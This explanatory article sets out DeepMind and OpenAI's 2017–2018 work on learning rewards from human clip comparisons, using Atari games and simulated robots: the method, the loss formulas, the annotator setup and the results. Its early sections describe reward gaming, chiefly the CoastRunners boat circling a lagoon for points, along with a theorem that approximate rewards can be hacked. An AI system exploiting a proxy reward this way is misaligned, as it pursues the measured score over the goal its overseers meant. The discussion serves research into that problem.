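# DeepMind's reward modeling agenda and preference learning in Atari games

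## What problem was reward modeling meant to solve?

Reward modeling is a method for training an artificial agent on a task whose goal is hard to write down as a formula. A person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from this feedback to rate the behaviour numerically, and the agent learns by trial and error to get high ratings. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to increase a numerical reward. Normally a programmer specifies that reward in advance.

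The AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI jointly scaled the method up to modern neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari video games and simulated robots from people's judgements of short video clips. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, though the version in that year's NIPS proceedings lists Brown under Google Brain. DeepMind announced the paper on 12 June 2017 in *Learning through human feedback*, a post in which Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called it the first results of a collaboration on technical AI safety. OpenAI published *Learning from human preferences* (2017) a day later.

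Two further papers came out in November 2018. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of expert play to the clip judgements. Four of its six authors were at DeepMind and two, Geoffrey Irving and Amodei, were at OpenAI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published on 19 November, proposed the method as a general way to build agents that do what their users intend. That paper came from DeepMind alone, where David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila was an intern.

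### Reinforcement learning in one game

Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600, illustrates the basic vocabulary. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and plays against the computer. At each step it receives an *observation*, an image of the screen 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and chooses an *action*. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, part of its documentation for the Atari software that researchers use, lists six actions: do nothing, press the fire button, move in either direction, and move in either direction while firing. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes.

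The environment also returns a *reward*. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as the change in the game's score. In Pong that means plus one when the ball gets past the opponent, minus one when it gets past the agent, and zero the rest of the time. The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

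$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues used 0.99 on Atari, so a point won 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the agent's present return. Their agents held each action for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so 100 steps last a little under seven seconds.

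Mnih and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a neural network to estimate the return that would follow from each available action. The agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, to discover better play. A reward can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, which makes it hard for the algorithm to work out which action deserves the credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. With one network design and no game-specific information, the program beat all earlier approaches on six of seven games and an expert human player on three.

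In this arrangement, the agent can learn the goal of Pong only from the reward and the signal that a game has ended. If the reward specifies the wrong goal, the agent has no other information to correct it with.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a much-cited case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the game's aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the race when it added the game to an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing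 into other boats and driving the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked as designed, but the assumption that more points meant better racing had failed. That assumption was roughly true for people, who wanted to finish, but false for an optimiser trained only on points. DeepMind (2020) later analysed the targets as a *shaping* reward, which is given for steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value and the agent receives the difference as it moves. Leaving discounting aside, a loop back to the starting point then earns nothing, whereas the lagoon loop earned points on every lap.

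Careless design contributed to the CoastRunners failure, but a later theoretical paper, *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, shows that even a carefully designed approximate reward carries no general guarantee against such failures. The paper calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. It proves that if the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, two rewards can be unhackable only when one of them is constant and so expresses no goal. The theorem establishes that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it, and useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is restricted.

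For household tasks, it is hard to write any reward at all. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure whether a table is clean. Even a movement that anyone can recognise takes work to specify. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward for a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The reward multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a term with small bonuses for height and other quantities. The robot did flip, but OpenAI itself described the backflip as inelegant.

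### The alternatives in 2017

If nobody can write the reward, a person has to convey the goal in some other way. One possibility was imitation, which meant recording an expert doing the task and training the policy to copy the recording. This requires no reward, but the expert must be able to do the task, not just recognise when it is done well. Ibarz and colleagues add that an agent which learns only by imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance. People also have no natural way to demonstrate some behaviours, such as how a many-jointed robot with a non-human body should walk.

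Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains an agent on that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for inferring the reward in 2000. In principle, the agent might outperform the expert, since it pursues the expert's apparent aim and need not copy the expert's mistakes. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. The method also still needs someone who can demonstrate the task, so it does not help with the walking robot.

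A person could also watch the agent and score what it does, and the score could serve directly as the reward. This requires no demonstration, and the person can respond to whatever the agent tries, but it takes too much time. Ibarz and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps, where a step is one choice of action. At normal playing speed, that is more than 900 hours for one agent on one game, and a person supplying every reward would have to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the amount of human feedback required would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before anyone could train such agents with it.

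In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues raised a further difficulty with some kinds of scoring. To rate how promising a position is, or how much better one action is than another, a person needs to know roughly how to play well from there, which leaves the human to solve the credit assignment problem. Judging outcomes requires less knowledge. A viewer can see that the ball went past the paddle without knowing which movement, a second earlier, was the mistake.

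In 2017, Christiano and colleagues proposed putting a learned reward model between the person and the agent. People compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. The agent can then train on the model's output indefinitely, while people look at only a small part of what it does. The researchers wanted a method that would work where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily perform it, that non-experts could use, and that would scale to large problems without taking much human time.

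### What earlier researchers had managed

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors, the first being Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012). Akrour's group had people compare whole runs of behaviour and learned a reward from the answers. Their method worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. It assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen by hand, and choosing the right features is already a fair part of specifying the task.

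Also in 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used short runs instead of whole ones. An expert judged which of two policies did better in short runs from the same starting state, and the system selected the comparisons so that few were needed. In the experiments, however, the expert was a simulation that drew its answers from the same statistical model the system was fitting. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear whether the method would work with real people or on complex tasks. Starting both runs from the same state also requires the ability to reset the environment at will, which the 2017 method doesn't need.

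TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, used real human trainers. It learned a model of their feedback, so it did not need a response to every action, but its tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn quickly. In other experiments with human trainers, the agent learned only during episodes when the trainer was giving feedback, which rules out tasks that take hundreds of hours to learn.

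The 2017 paper's claimed contribution is therefore mostly scale. Its tasks include simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games played from the screen image without hand-made features. Contractors rather than researchers gave most of the feedback on the standard tasks. Compared with Akrour's experiments, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human labour, partly because the clips were short. The team describes these as by far the most complex behaviours yet learned from human feedback. This is its own assessment, but the contrast with the earlier tasks is large enough to make it believable.

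### Why Atari

Researchers can use Atari games to test a method meant for tasks without a reward because the games keep score. They can withhold the score during training and then use it to grade the result.

The games were also convenient. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning problems with a common interface. It runs them at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, though human feedback can't be sped up in the same way. Over 500 games exist for the console, and commercial developers designed them to interest human players, not to suit a particular algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used the same seven games as Mnih and colleagues had in 2013: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

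Besides switching off the reward signal, the team blacked out the on-screen score in all seven games, since a network could learn to read it. They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. They stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended, because it could infer from those signals that something had gone badly.

Because the score was hidden from the agent, the researchers could treat it as the *true reward* and compare their agents with others trained on it directly. They could also replace the human in many experiments with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. The oracle labels clips instantly and without mistakes, so the team could easily repeat runs and vary the number of labels. Comparisons between agents are safest within a single paper. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning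 Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had come to evaluate Atari agents in very different ways.

This arrangement has a weakness, because an agent that does well by the hidden score has recovered a goal that a game designer had already written down, and a score can be a poor guide to what people want. Atari has mild cases of this. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best-scoring policy among those they compared was to do nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. Christiano and colleagues accepted that their method's practical use was in tasks with no score. For those tasks, they stated a goal in ordinary language, trained an agent towards it, and had a person judge how well the agent's behaviour met it.

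## How does an agent learn a reward from pairwise comparisons?

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, at the same time. At the start, the agent plays at random and the reward model's outputs are meaningless. Three processes running in parallel improve both networks.

As the agent plays, the reward model assigns a number to each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the sum of those numbers. Meanwhile, a program cuts clips from the recorded play and sends them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip of each pair. Supervised learning, which fits a network to examples with known answers, keeps adjusting the reward model to match the person's choices, and the agent continues training with the updated model.

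The processes run asynchronously, so if the person takes a break, the agent keeps training on the current reward model. In the Atari experiments with human feedback, people answered 5,500 queries per game. Each query showed two clips of 25 agent steps, so they saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or about 0.55 percent.

Leike and colleagues describe the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. Once the reward model has produced a reward, training the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and in principle any reinforcement learning algorithm will do. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes code the company later released, which has the same division. The code includes a reward model that users can plug into any agent, an example agent with a choice of three learning algorithms, and a web page for collecting the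 labels.

The reward changes as labels come in, so behaviour that earned a high reward an hour ago may earn a low one now. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and which other researchers had already used with changing rewards. They used advantage actor-critic for Atari and trust region policy optimization for the simulated robots. They kept the settings that worked for normal rewards, except that for the robots they adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions varied. They did this because an agent that settles into a habit too early may never try behaviour that the updated reward model scores highly.

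### From a choice to a number

In Atari, the reward model's input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single screen would not show which way the ball in Pong is moving. The network passes the images through four convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and then a layer of 64 units, before outputting one number. For the robots, whose observations are much simpler than images, a network with two layers of 64 units is enough.

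The person never supplies such a number. Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare two clips much more consistently than they could score one, especially on the robot tasks. But reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and a label says only that one stretch of 25 steps was better than another. To connect the two, the team used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The model treats the reward as a hidden quantity that explains the person's choices:

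$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first. The observation and action at step $t$ of the first clip are $o^1_t$ and $a^1_t$, and likewise for the second. The reward model is $\hat{r}$, and the hats mark estimates. Each sum runs over all the steps of a clip. $\hat{P}$ is thus the predicted probability that the person will choose the first clip. (In Atari the reward model leaves out the action and uses the four latest screens instead of a single observation.)

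Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums for the first and second clips, then $\hat{P} = 1/(1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)})$. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as $S_1 - S_2$ grows. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

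The sums contain no discount factor, unlike the agent's return, so the formula assumes that the person doesn't care whether a good event comes early or late in the clip. This seems harmless over 1.7 seconds, though the team notes that explicit discounting would also have been reasonable.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the predicted probabilities agree with the recorded labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

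$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big[\, \mu_1 \log \hat{P} + \mu_2 \log (1 - \hat{P}) \,\big]$$

The sum runs over $\mathcal{D}$, the collection of labelled pairs, and the logarithm is natural. The predicted probability that the person prefers the second clip is $1 - \hat{P}$. Each label consists of two numbers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If the person prefers the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0, and the reverse holds if they prefer the second. If they call a tie, both are 0.5. If they say they can't tell, the team discards the pair.

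Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.731. The pair adds $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$ to the loss if the person prefers the first clip, and $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$ if they prefer the second. Training then changes the parameters to lower the total loss, and a preference for the second clip pushes them toward narrowing or reversing the gap.

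A single label can't show which of the 25 steps made a clip better. The formula uses only the sum of the outputs for each clip, so one comparison raises the outputs for all the steps of the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers those of the other clip. Over many comparisons, these changes roughly cancel for images that appear equally often in preferred and rejected clips. Images of the ball passing the opponent's paddle appear mostly in preferred clips, so their outputs rise. The network can thus learn separate rewards for separate steps from comparisons of whole clips.

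Ties also help train the reward model. In games where points are rare, two clips often contain none, and the synthetic oracle, the program that labels clips by the game's score, reports a tie. The loss on a tied pair is smallest when the predicted rewards for each clip add up to the same total, so the reward model learns that many different-looking stretches of play are worth the same. Ibarz and colleagues point out that even a perfect prediction leaves a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, on a tie, so a high loss can simply mean that the game produces many ties. Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as they were not too common, and ties never made up a large majority of their data.

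### Allowing for wrong answers

In the basic formula, a person's chance of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the difference between the clips grows. Real people press the wrong key now and then however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers go to each clip, so the corrected probability, in the form that Ibarz and colleagues write out, is

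$$\hat{P}_e = 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05$$

The corrected probability always stays between 0.05 and 0.95. In the example, 0.731 becomes 0.708. The loss is then 0.345 if the person agrees with the prediction and 1.231 if not, so the correction makes little difference. It matters much more when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. With a gap of 10 between the sums, the basic formula gives an answer that contradicts the prediction a probability of about 0.00005.

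| Gap between the sums | Person's choice | Loss without correction | Loss with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clip with the higher sum | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 1 | Clip with the lower sum | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 10 | Clip with the higher sum | 0.00005 | 0.051 |
| 10 | Clip with the lower sum | 10.000 | 2.995 |

Without the correction, a single accidental wrong choice adds as much loss as about 32 correctly predicted pairs with a gap of 1, and the network would distort its other predictions to reduce it. The correction keeps the loss from such a mistake just below 3.

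The levelling-off matters more than the lower loss, because training depends on the slope of the loss, not its height. At a gap of 10 with a contrary label, the uncorrected loss falls by almost 1 for each unit the gap narrows. The corrected loss falls by only about 0.0008, so the label has almost no effect on training. At a gap of 1, the correction lowers the slope only from 0.73 to 0.61, so a contrary label keeps most of its effect. The correction therefore sharply reduces a label's effect only when the rest of the evidence is strongly against it.

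The formula assumes that annotators answer at random 10 percent of the time. A random answer on a clear-cut pair is wrong half the time, so this implies an error rate of 5 percent. The assumption was about right, since Ibarz and colleagues later observed rates of 5 to 10 percent among their own annotators.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

If the reward model added 1 to its output at every step, the sums in the example would become 27 and 26, because both clips have 25 steps. The gap would still be 1 and the probability would still be 0.731. Any other constant added at every step would cancel in the same way. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

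If play never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 raises every policy's return by about 100. The learning algorithm still has to handle this large offset, even though it is irrelevant to the choice of policy. Christiano and colleagues remove the offset by normalising the reward model's output to a mean of zero.

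Both the 2017 and the 2018 papers also treat the scale of the rewards as arbitrary and set it by hand, to a standard deviation of 0.05 in Atari. Multiplying every reward by 2 leaves the best policy unchanged but, unlike adding a constant, changes the predicted probabilities. In the example, the gap becomes 2 and the probability 0.881. The labels therefore constrain the scale to some extent, but the scale they favor depends on how predictably people choose, not on what size of reward suits a learning algorithm. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the rewards get bigger, and only the limits placed on the network stop them from growing. The 2017 team chose 0.05 so that it could keep the algorithm settings it used with the real score. Ibarz and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale.

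Errors at this stage are hard to find because a reward model can predict preferences accurately and still be useless to the agent that trains on it. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding the system as a side project. His training runs failed for a couple of months because of faults in how he normalised the rewards and the pixel data, even though the reward model predicted preferences accurately throughout. This is expected, at least for the reward fault, because shifting or stretching all the rewards doesn't change which clip has the higher sum.

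### Fitting a large network to few labels

A few thousand labels is a small training set for a neural network that processes images. On the team's hardware, the reward model trained on about one label for every ten steps the agent took. Over 50 million steps, it trained on 5,500 labels a total of 5 million times, or roughly 900 times each. With so much repetition, a network can easily memorise the labels without learning anything that applies to new clips, which is called overfitting.

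To detect overfitting, the researchers kept a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37 percent, out of training and used them to check the predictions. They also applied L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values to make memorising harder. Too strong a penalty prevents the network from learning, and the right strength changes as labels accumulate, so they adjusted it automatically to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the penalty grows when the held-out loss exceeds 0.60 and shrinks when it falls below 0.44. In Atari they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

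Finally, the team trained three reward models instead of one. Each had its own training sample, drawn with replacement from the full collection of labels and equal to it in size, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. The team normalised each model's outputs separately, then averaged the three to get the agent's reward. Without normalisation, the model with the largest outputs would have dominated the average.

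### Choosing which clips to show

The three reward models are trained on different samples, so their predictions differ, especially for play unlike anything in the labels. Christiano and colleagues used these differences to choose which pairs a person would compare. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each reward model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. According to the proceedings version of the paper, the candidates came from the agent's latest play so that the labels reflected its current behavior.

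The program gave priority to pairs on which its three models' predictions varied most. This differs slightly from OpenAI's announcement, which described it as asking about the pairs where the system is most uncertain which clip is better. If all three models give the first clip a probability of 0.5, the outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but the variance is zero and the pair has a low priority. If they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair has a high priority. The distinction is sensible because agreement on 0.5 may just mean that the clips are equally good, in which case a label would add little, whereas disagreement shows that the existing labels don't settle which clip is better.

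Selecting pairs by how much the reward models disagree has the weakest support of any engineering choice in the 2017 system. Disagreement is a crude guide because it doesn't measure whether the answer would change what the agent does, and the models may disagree about a pair because it shows some oddity that hardly matters to good play. The researchers would have preferred to select pairs by the expected value of the information, but left that to future work. Their own tests showed that selection by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues chose pairs at random instead.

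### When to ask

Before the agent began to learn in Atari, people or the oracle labelled 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy acting at random, and the team trained the reward model for 200 passes through this data. If the agent had started with an untrained reward model, it might have learned a bad policy from meaningless rewards and never recovered.

After that, the rate of labelling fell roughly in proportion to

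$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames of training so far. After 5 million frames, labels arrived at half the initial rate, and after 45 million at a tenth of it. The schedule is a compromise. Early labels are valuable because everything the agent learns depends on them, but some have to wait until the agent has reached parts of the game that a beginner never sees. With human annotators the schedule was only approximate, since contractors worked at uneven rates. For the robots, a quarter of the labels came at the start and the rate then declined faster.

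The Atari reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 labels. Labels were scarce, but old ones described play that the agent had left behind. If the program had kept them all, each new label would have had less influence as the collection grew, just when the agent was entering new situations. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the program had dropped the first 2,500, including all 500 on the random policy's play.

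### What the annotators did

The contractors who did most of the labelling didn't know how the algorithm worked. They signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet and opened a web page that showed two clips side by side. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key to record a tie and the down key if they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

With very short clips, people spent most of their time figuring out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer rose in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this held, so that people wouldn't waste time getting oriented or watch more than necessary.

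Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about. Their main instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed. For example, a clip of the agent shooting an enemy ship is better than one of an enemy ship shooting the agent. Contractors were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, such as how many lives it had left or which level it had reached.

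Clips almost never start from the same state, so one may look better merely because the agent was already doing well. This last rule, to judge only visible events, compensates for that. It also keeps the labels consistent with the formula. The reward model is supposed to estimate the reward for what happens during a clip, while the agent works out what those events will lead to, so a contractor who rewarded a promising position would be mixing the two tasks.

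Contractors also received a sentence or two about good and bad play in each game. In Pong, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past the agent's own. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it was good to shoot fish and enemy submarines and pick up divers, and very bad to run out of air or get hit. A second set of instructions for the driving game Enduro replaced the usual aim with staying level with the other cars. The contractors were therefore applying the researchers' stated goal rather than choosing their own, and for the standard games that goal closely follows the scoring rules.

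The robot instructions were more exact, and some came close to a written reward function. For the one-legged Hopper, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, and its height only broke ties. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, contractors were told that being near for part of the clip and far for the rest is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A penalty equal to the square of the distance fits this rule, since half a clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 gives an average penalty of 2, while a constant distance of 1 gives a penalty of 1. A penalty equal to the distance itself would average 1 in both cases, so it could not express the rule. Contractors could apply the rule in plain English without working out a function that fitted it, which was left to the reward model.

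### Closing off other sources of information

This setup tests learning from people only if the agent has no other way to find out the goal. Blacking out the on-screen score removed the most obvious one. A reward model that could detect the score would have predicted the oracle's labels very well without learning anything about the game itself.

The end of an episode also leaks information about the reward, though less obviously. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation-learning algorithms, illustrates this with two standard practice tasks, which an agent can learn from a constant reward with the right sign. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step will learn to balance the pole, because that makes the episode last longer. In MountainCar, the episode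 ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a reward of minus 1 at every step is enough to make the agent hurry there.

This is especially a problem when learning from comparisons, because a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out of the labels. The labels therefore don't fix the constant's value, yet it determines what the agent does when episodes vary in length. An algorithm could succeed or fail because its rewards happened to be positive or negative, regardless of people's comparisons. By default, the library doesn't allow the 2017 method to run on such tasks.

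Christiano and colleagues removed the leak by making every episode appear the same length or endless. The original robot tasks ended when, for example, the robot fell over. In the modified versions, the robot stays on the ground and incurs a penalty, which the agent has to learn about from the labels. The team also removed a penalty for large forces at the joints, because a person watching a video can't see them. This was reasonable, but it means the robot experiments tested the method only on goals that people can judge by eye.

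In Atari, the game restarted whenever it ended, but the agent received no end-of-game signal, so it experienced one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the oracle counted the end of a game as a penalty when comparing clips. Human annotators had an equivalent rule, which treated a clip showing the agent dying as definitely bad and a clip that began after the death as average play.

The penalty is a weaker signal than the end of a game. When a game ends, the agent loses all the points it could still have scored, but it can outweigh a fixed penalty by scoring more. Ibarz and colleagues kept the same arrangement in 2018 and saw this effect in Seaquest, where the submarine has to surface for air. Their agents never learned to surface, because the extra time for shooting enemies was worth more than the small penalty for running out of air.

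## What did the 2017 experiments show?

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on 15 standard tasks that already had a reward (eight with simulated robots and seven Atari games) and on three behaviours that had none. For each standard task, they trained some agents on a person's labels, some on the synthetic oracle's labels, and some on the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The last group was the baseline, and the researchers wanted the agents trained on labels to do nearly as well as it did, not to beat it.

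The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Five of them require a robot to travel: Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the Swimmer, the Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The sixth is Reacher, and the last two involve balancing one or two poles on a cart. The researchers included the single pole for comparison because it is about as complex as the tasks in earlier research.

People gave 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. For the robot tasks, the oracle gave 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. The paper repeats those three numbers for Atari, almost certainly by mistake, because each Atari run began with 500 labels on random play, more than the 350 listed. In its Atari results, the paper gives a figure of 3,300 synthetic labels, and its tests of individual components used 5,500. A separate comparison uses "40% fewer" labels than the human runs, which is also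 3,300.

With synthetic labels, the robot results are averages over five runs and the Atari results are averages over three, but each result with human labels comes from a single run. One of the paper's authors labelled Reacher and Half-Cheetah because time was short. The evidence that people unfamiliar with the algorithm can teach these tasks therefore consists of 13 runs, one per task.

### Simulated robots

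On all eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 preference labels performed nearly as well on average as agents trained on the true reward. However, their training was less stable and their results varied more.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than the baseline, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the learned reward might be better shaped, because the reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. If a crouch usually comes before a long hop, for example, the clips that people or the oracle prefer will tend to contain both, so the model will also give the crouch a higher reward. The agent then gets credit earlier than it would under the true reward.

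Matthew Rahtz noticed something similar in Pong when he rebuilt the system. In the notes published with his code, he reports that his reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game awards no points for that and the model had learned only from synthetic labels. This makes the shaping explanation plausible, but Christiano and colleagues also named subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards and their use of the entropy bonus as possible explanations that they had not ruled out.

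Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than the oracle's synthetic labels. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as effective as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On Ant, however, human labels did significantly better, apparently because contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

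### Atari games

The Atari results were more mixed. With synthetic labels, the agents fell into three groups:

| Games | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider, Pong | Matched the baseline or came close with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Q\*bert | Eventually came near the baseline, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never matched the baseline |

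In Space Invaders the agents often passed the first level, and in Breakout they scored 20, or 50 with enough labels. The seventh game, Enduro, was hard even for the baseline agent, because players earn points by passing other cars and an agent that tries actions at random rarely passes one. Learning from synthetic labels was difficult for the same reason.

On most of the games, the 5,500 human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels. They were often about as good as 3,300 synthetic labels, which makes a human label roughly 60% as useful as a synthetic one.

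Two games departed from this pattern. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, although agents trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the baseline. In Enduro, human labels helped because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent outperformed the baseline. Its results were comparable to those of DQN, the algorithm Mnih and colleagues had developed at DeepMind.

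In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues described the best and worst results somewhat differently. They called the Enduro results superhuman and wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Q\*bert and Breakout. The Breakout claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of substantial improvement. However, the paper's scores of 20 and 50 come from synthetic labels, so the announcement may refer to the run with human labels.

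OpenAI published videos of the trained agents with a bar showing how much the system predicted a person would approve of the current behaviour. OpenAI concluded from them that the agents had learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, to anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong, and to recover from crashes in Enduro. The videos illustrate these behaviours but do not measure them. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues also found that their Seaquest agents could value oxygen without going to get it.

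The comparison between people and the oracle is the least secure part of these results because it sets a single run with human labels against an average of three with synthetic labels. A difference between them could come from the labels or from luck. The large differences in Q\*bert and Enduro are probably real, since what people could see or chose to reward plausibly explains each one. The differences on the other games are too small to show which source of labels is better.

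### Behaviours with no existing reward

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on goals without a score. They trained three new behaviours with the same settings as before and gave the feedback themselves.

In the best-known experiment, the simulated Hopper robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement consistently. The training used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI, the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, because the simulation ran much faster than real time. If each clip lasted a second and a half, as in the other robot experiments, the person saw at most 45 minutes of that experience.

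The alternative was the reward function that OpenAI staff had spent two hours writing. In mathematical notation it is

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $s$ is its backward speed, and $v$ is the sum over the three joints of each joint's action times its speed. To write this formula, someone had to think of four quantities that go with a good backflip, decide how to combine them, and choose three weights, while a person comparing clips only had to see which looked more like a backflip.

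OpenAI found the flip learned from comparisons much more elegant than the one trained with a handwritten reward. This result favours the new method, but the test was informal. It covered only one behaviour, the people who judged the result had developed the method, and the hour of labelling doesn't include the work of building the system. However, that system can be reused for many tasks, while a handwritten reward has to be written again for each one.

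In the second behaviour, the Half-Cheetah moved forward on one leg. Learning this took 800 comparisons and again less than an hour. The third behaviour was keeping level with other cars in Enduro. The agent learned this from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, less than a tenth of a standard Atari run. It stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of the episode, although changes in the background disrupted this.

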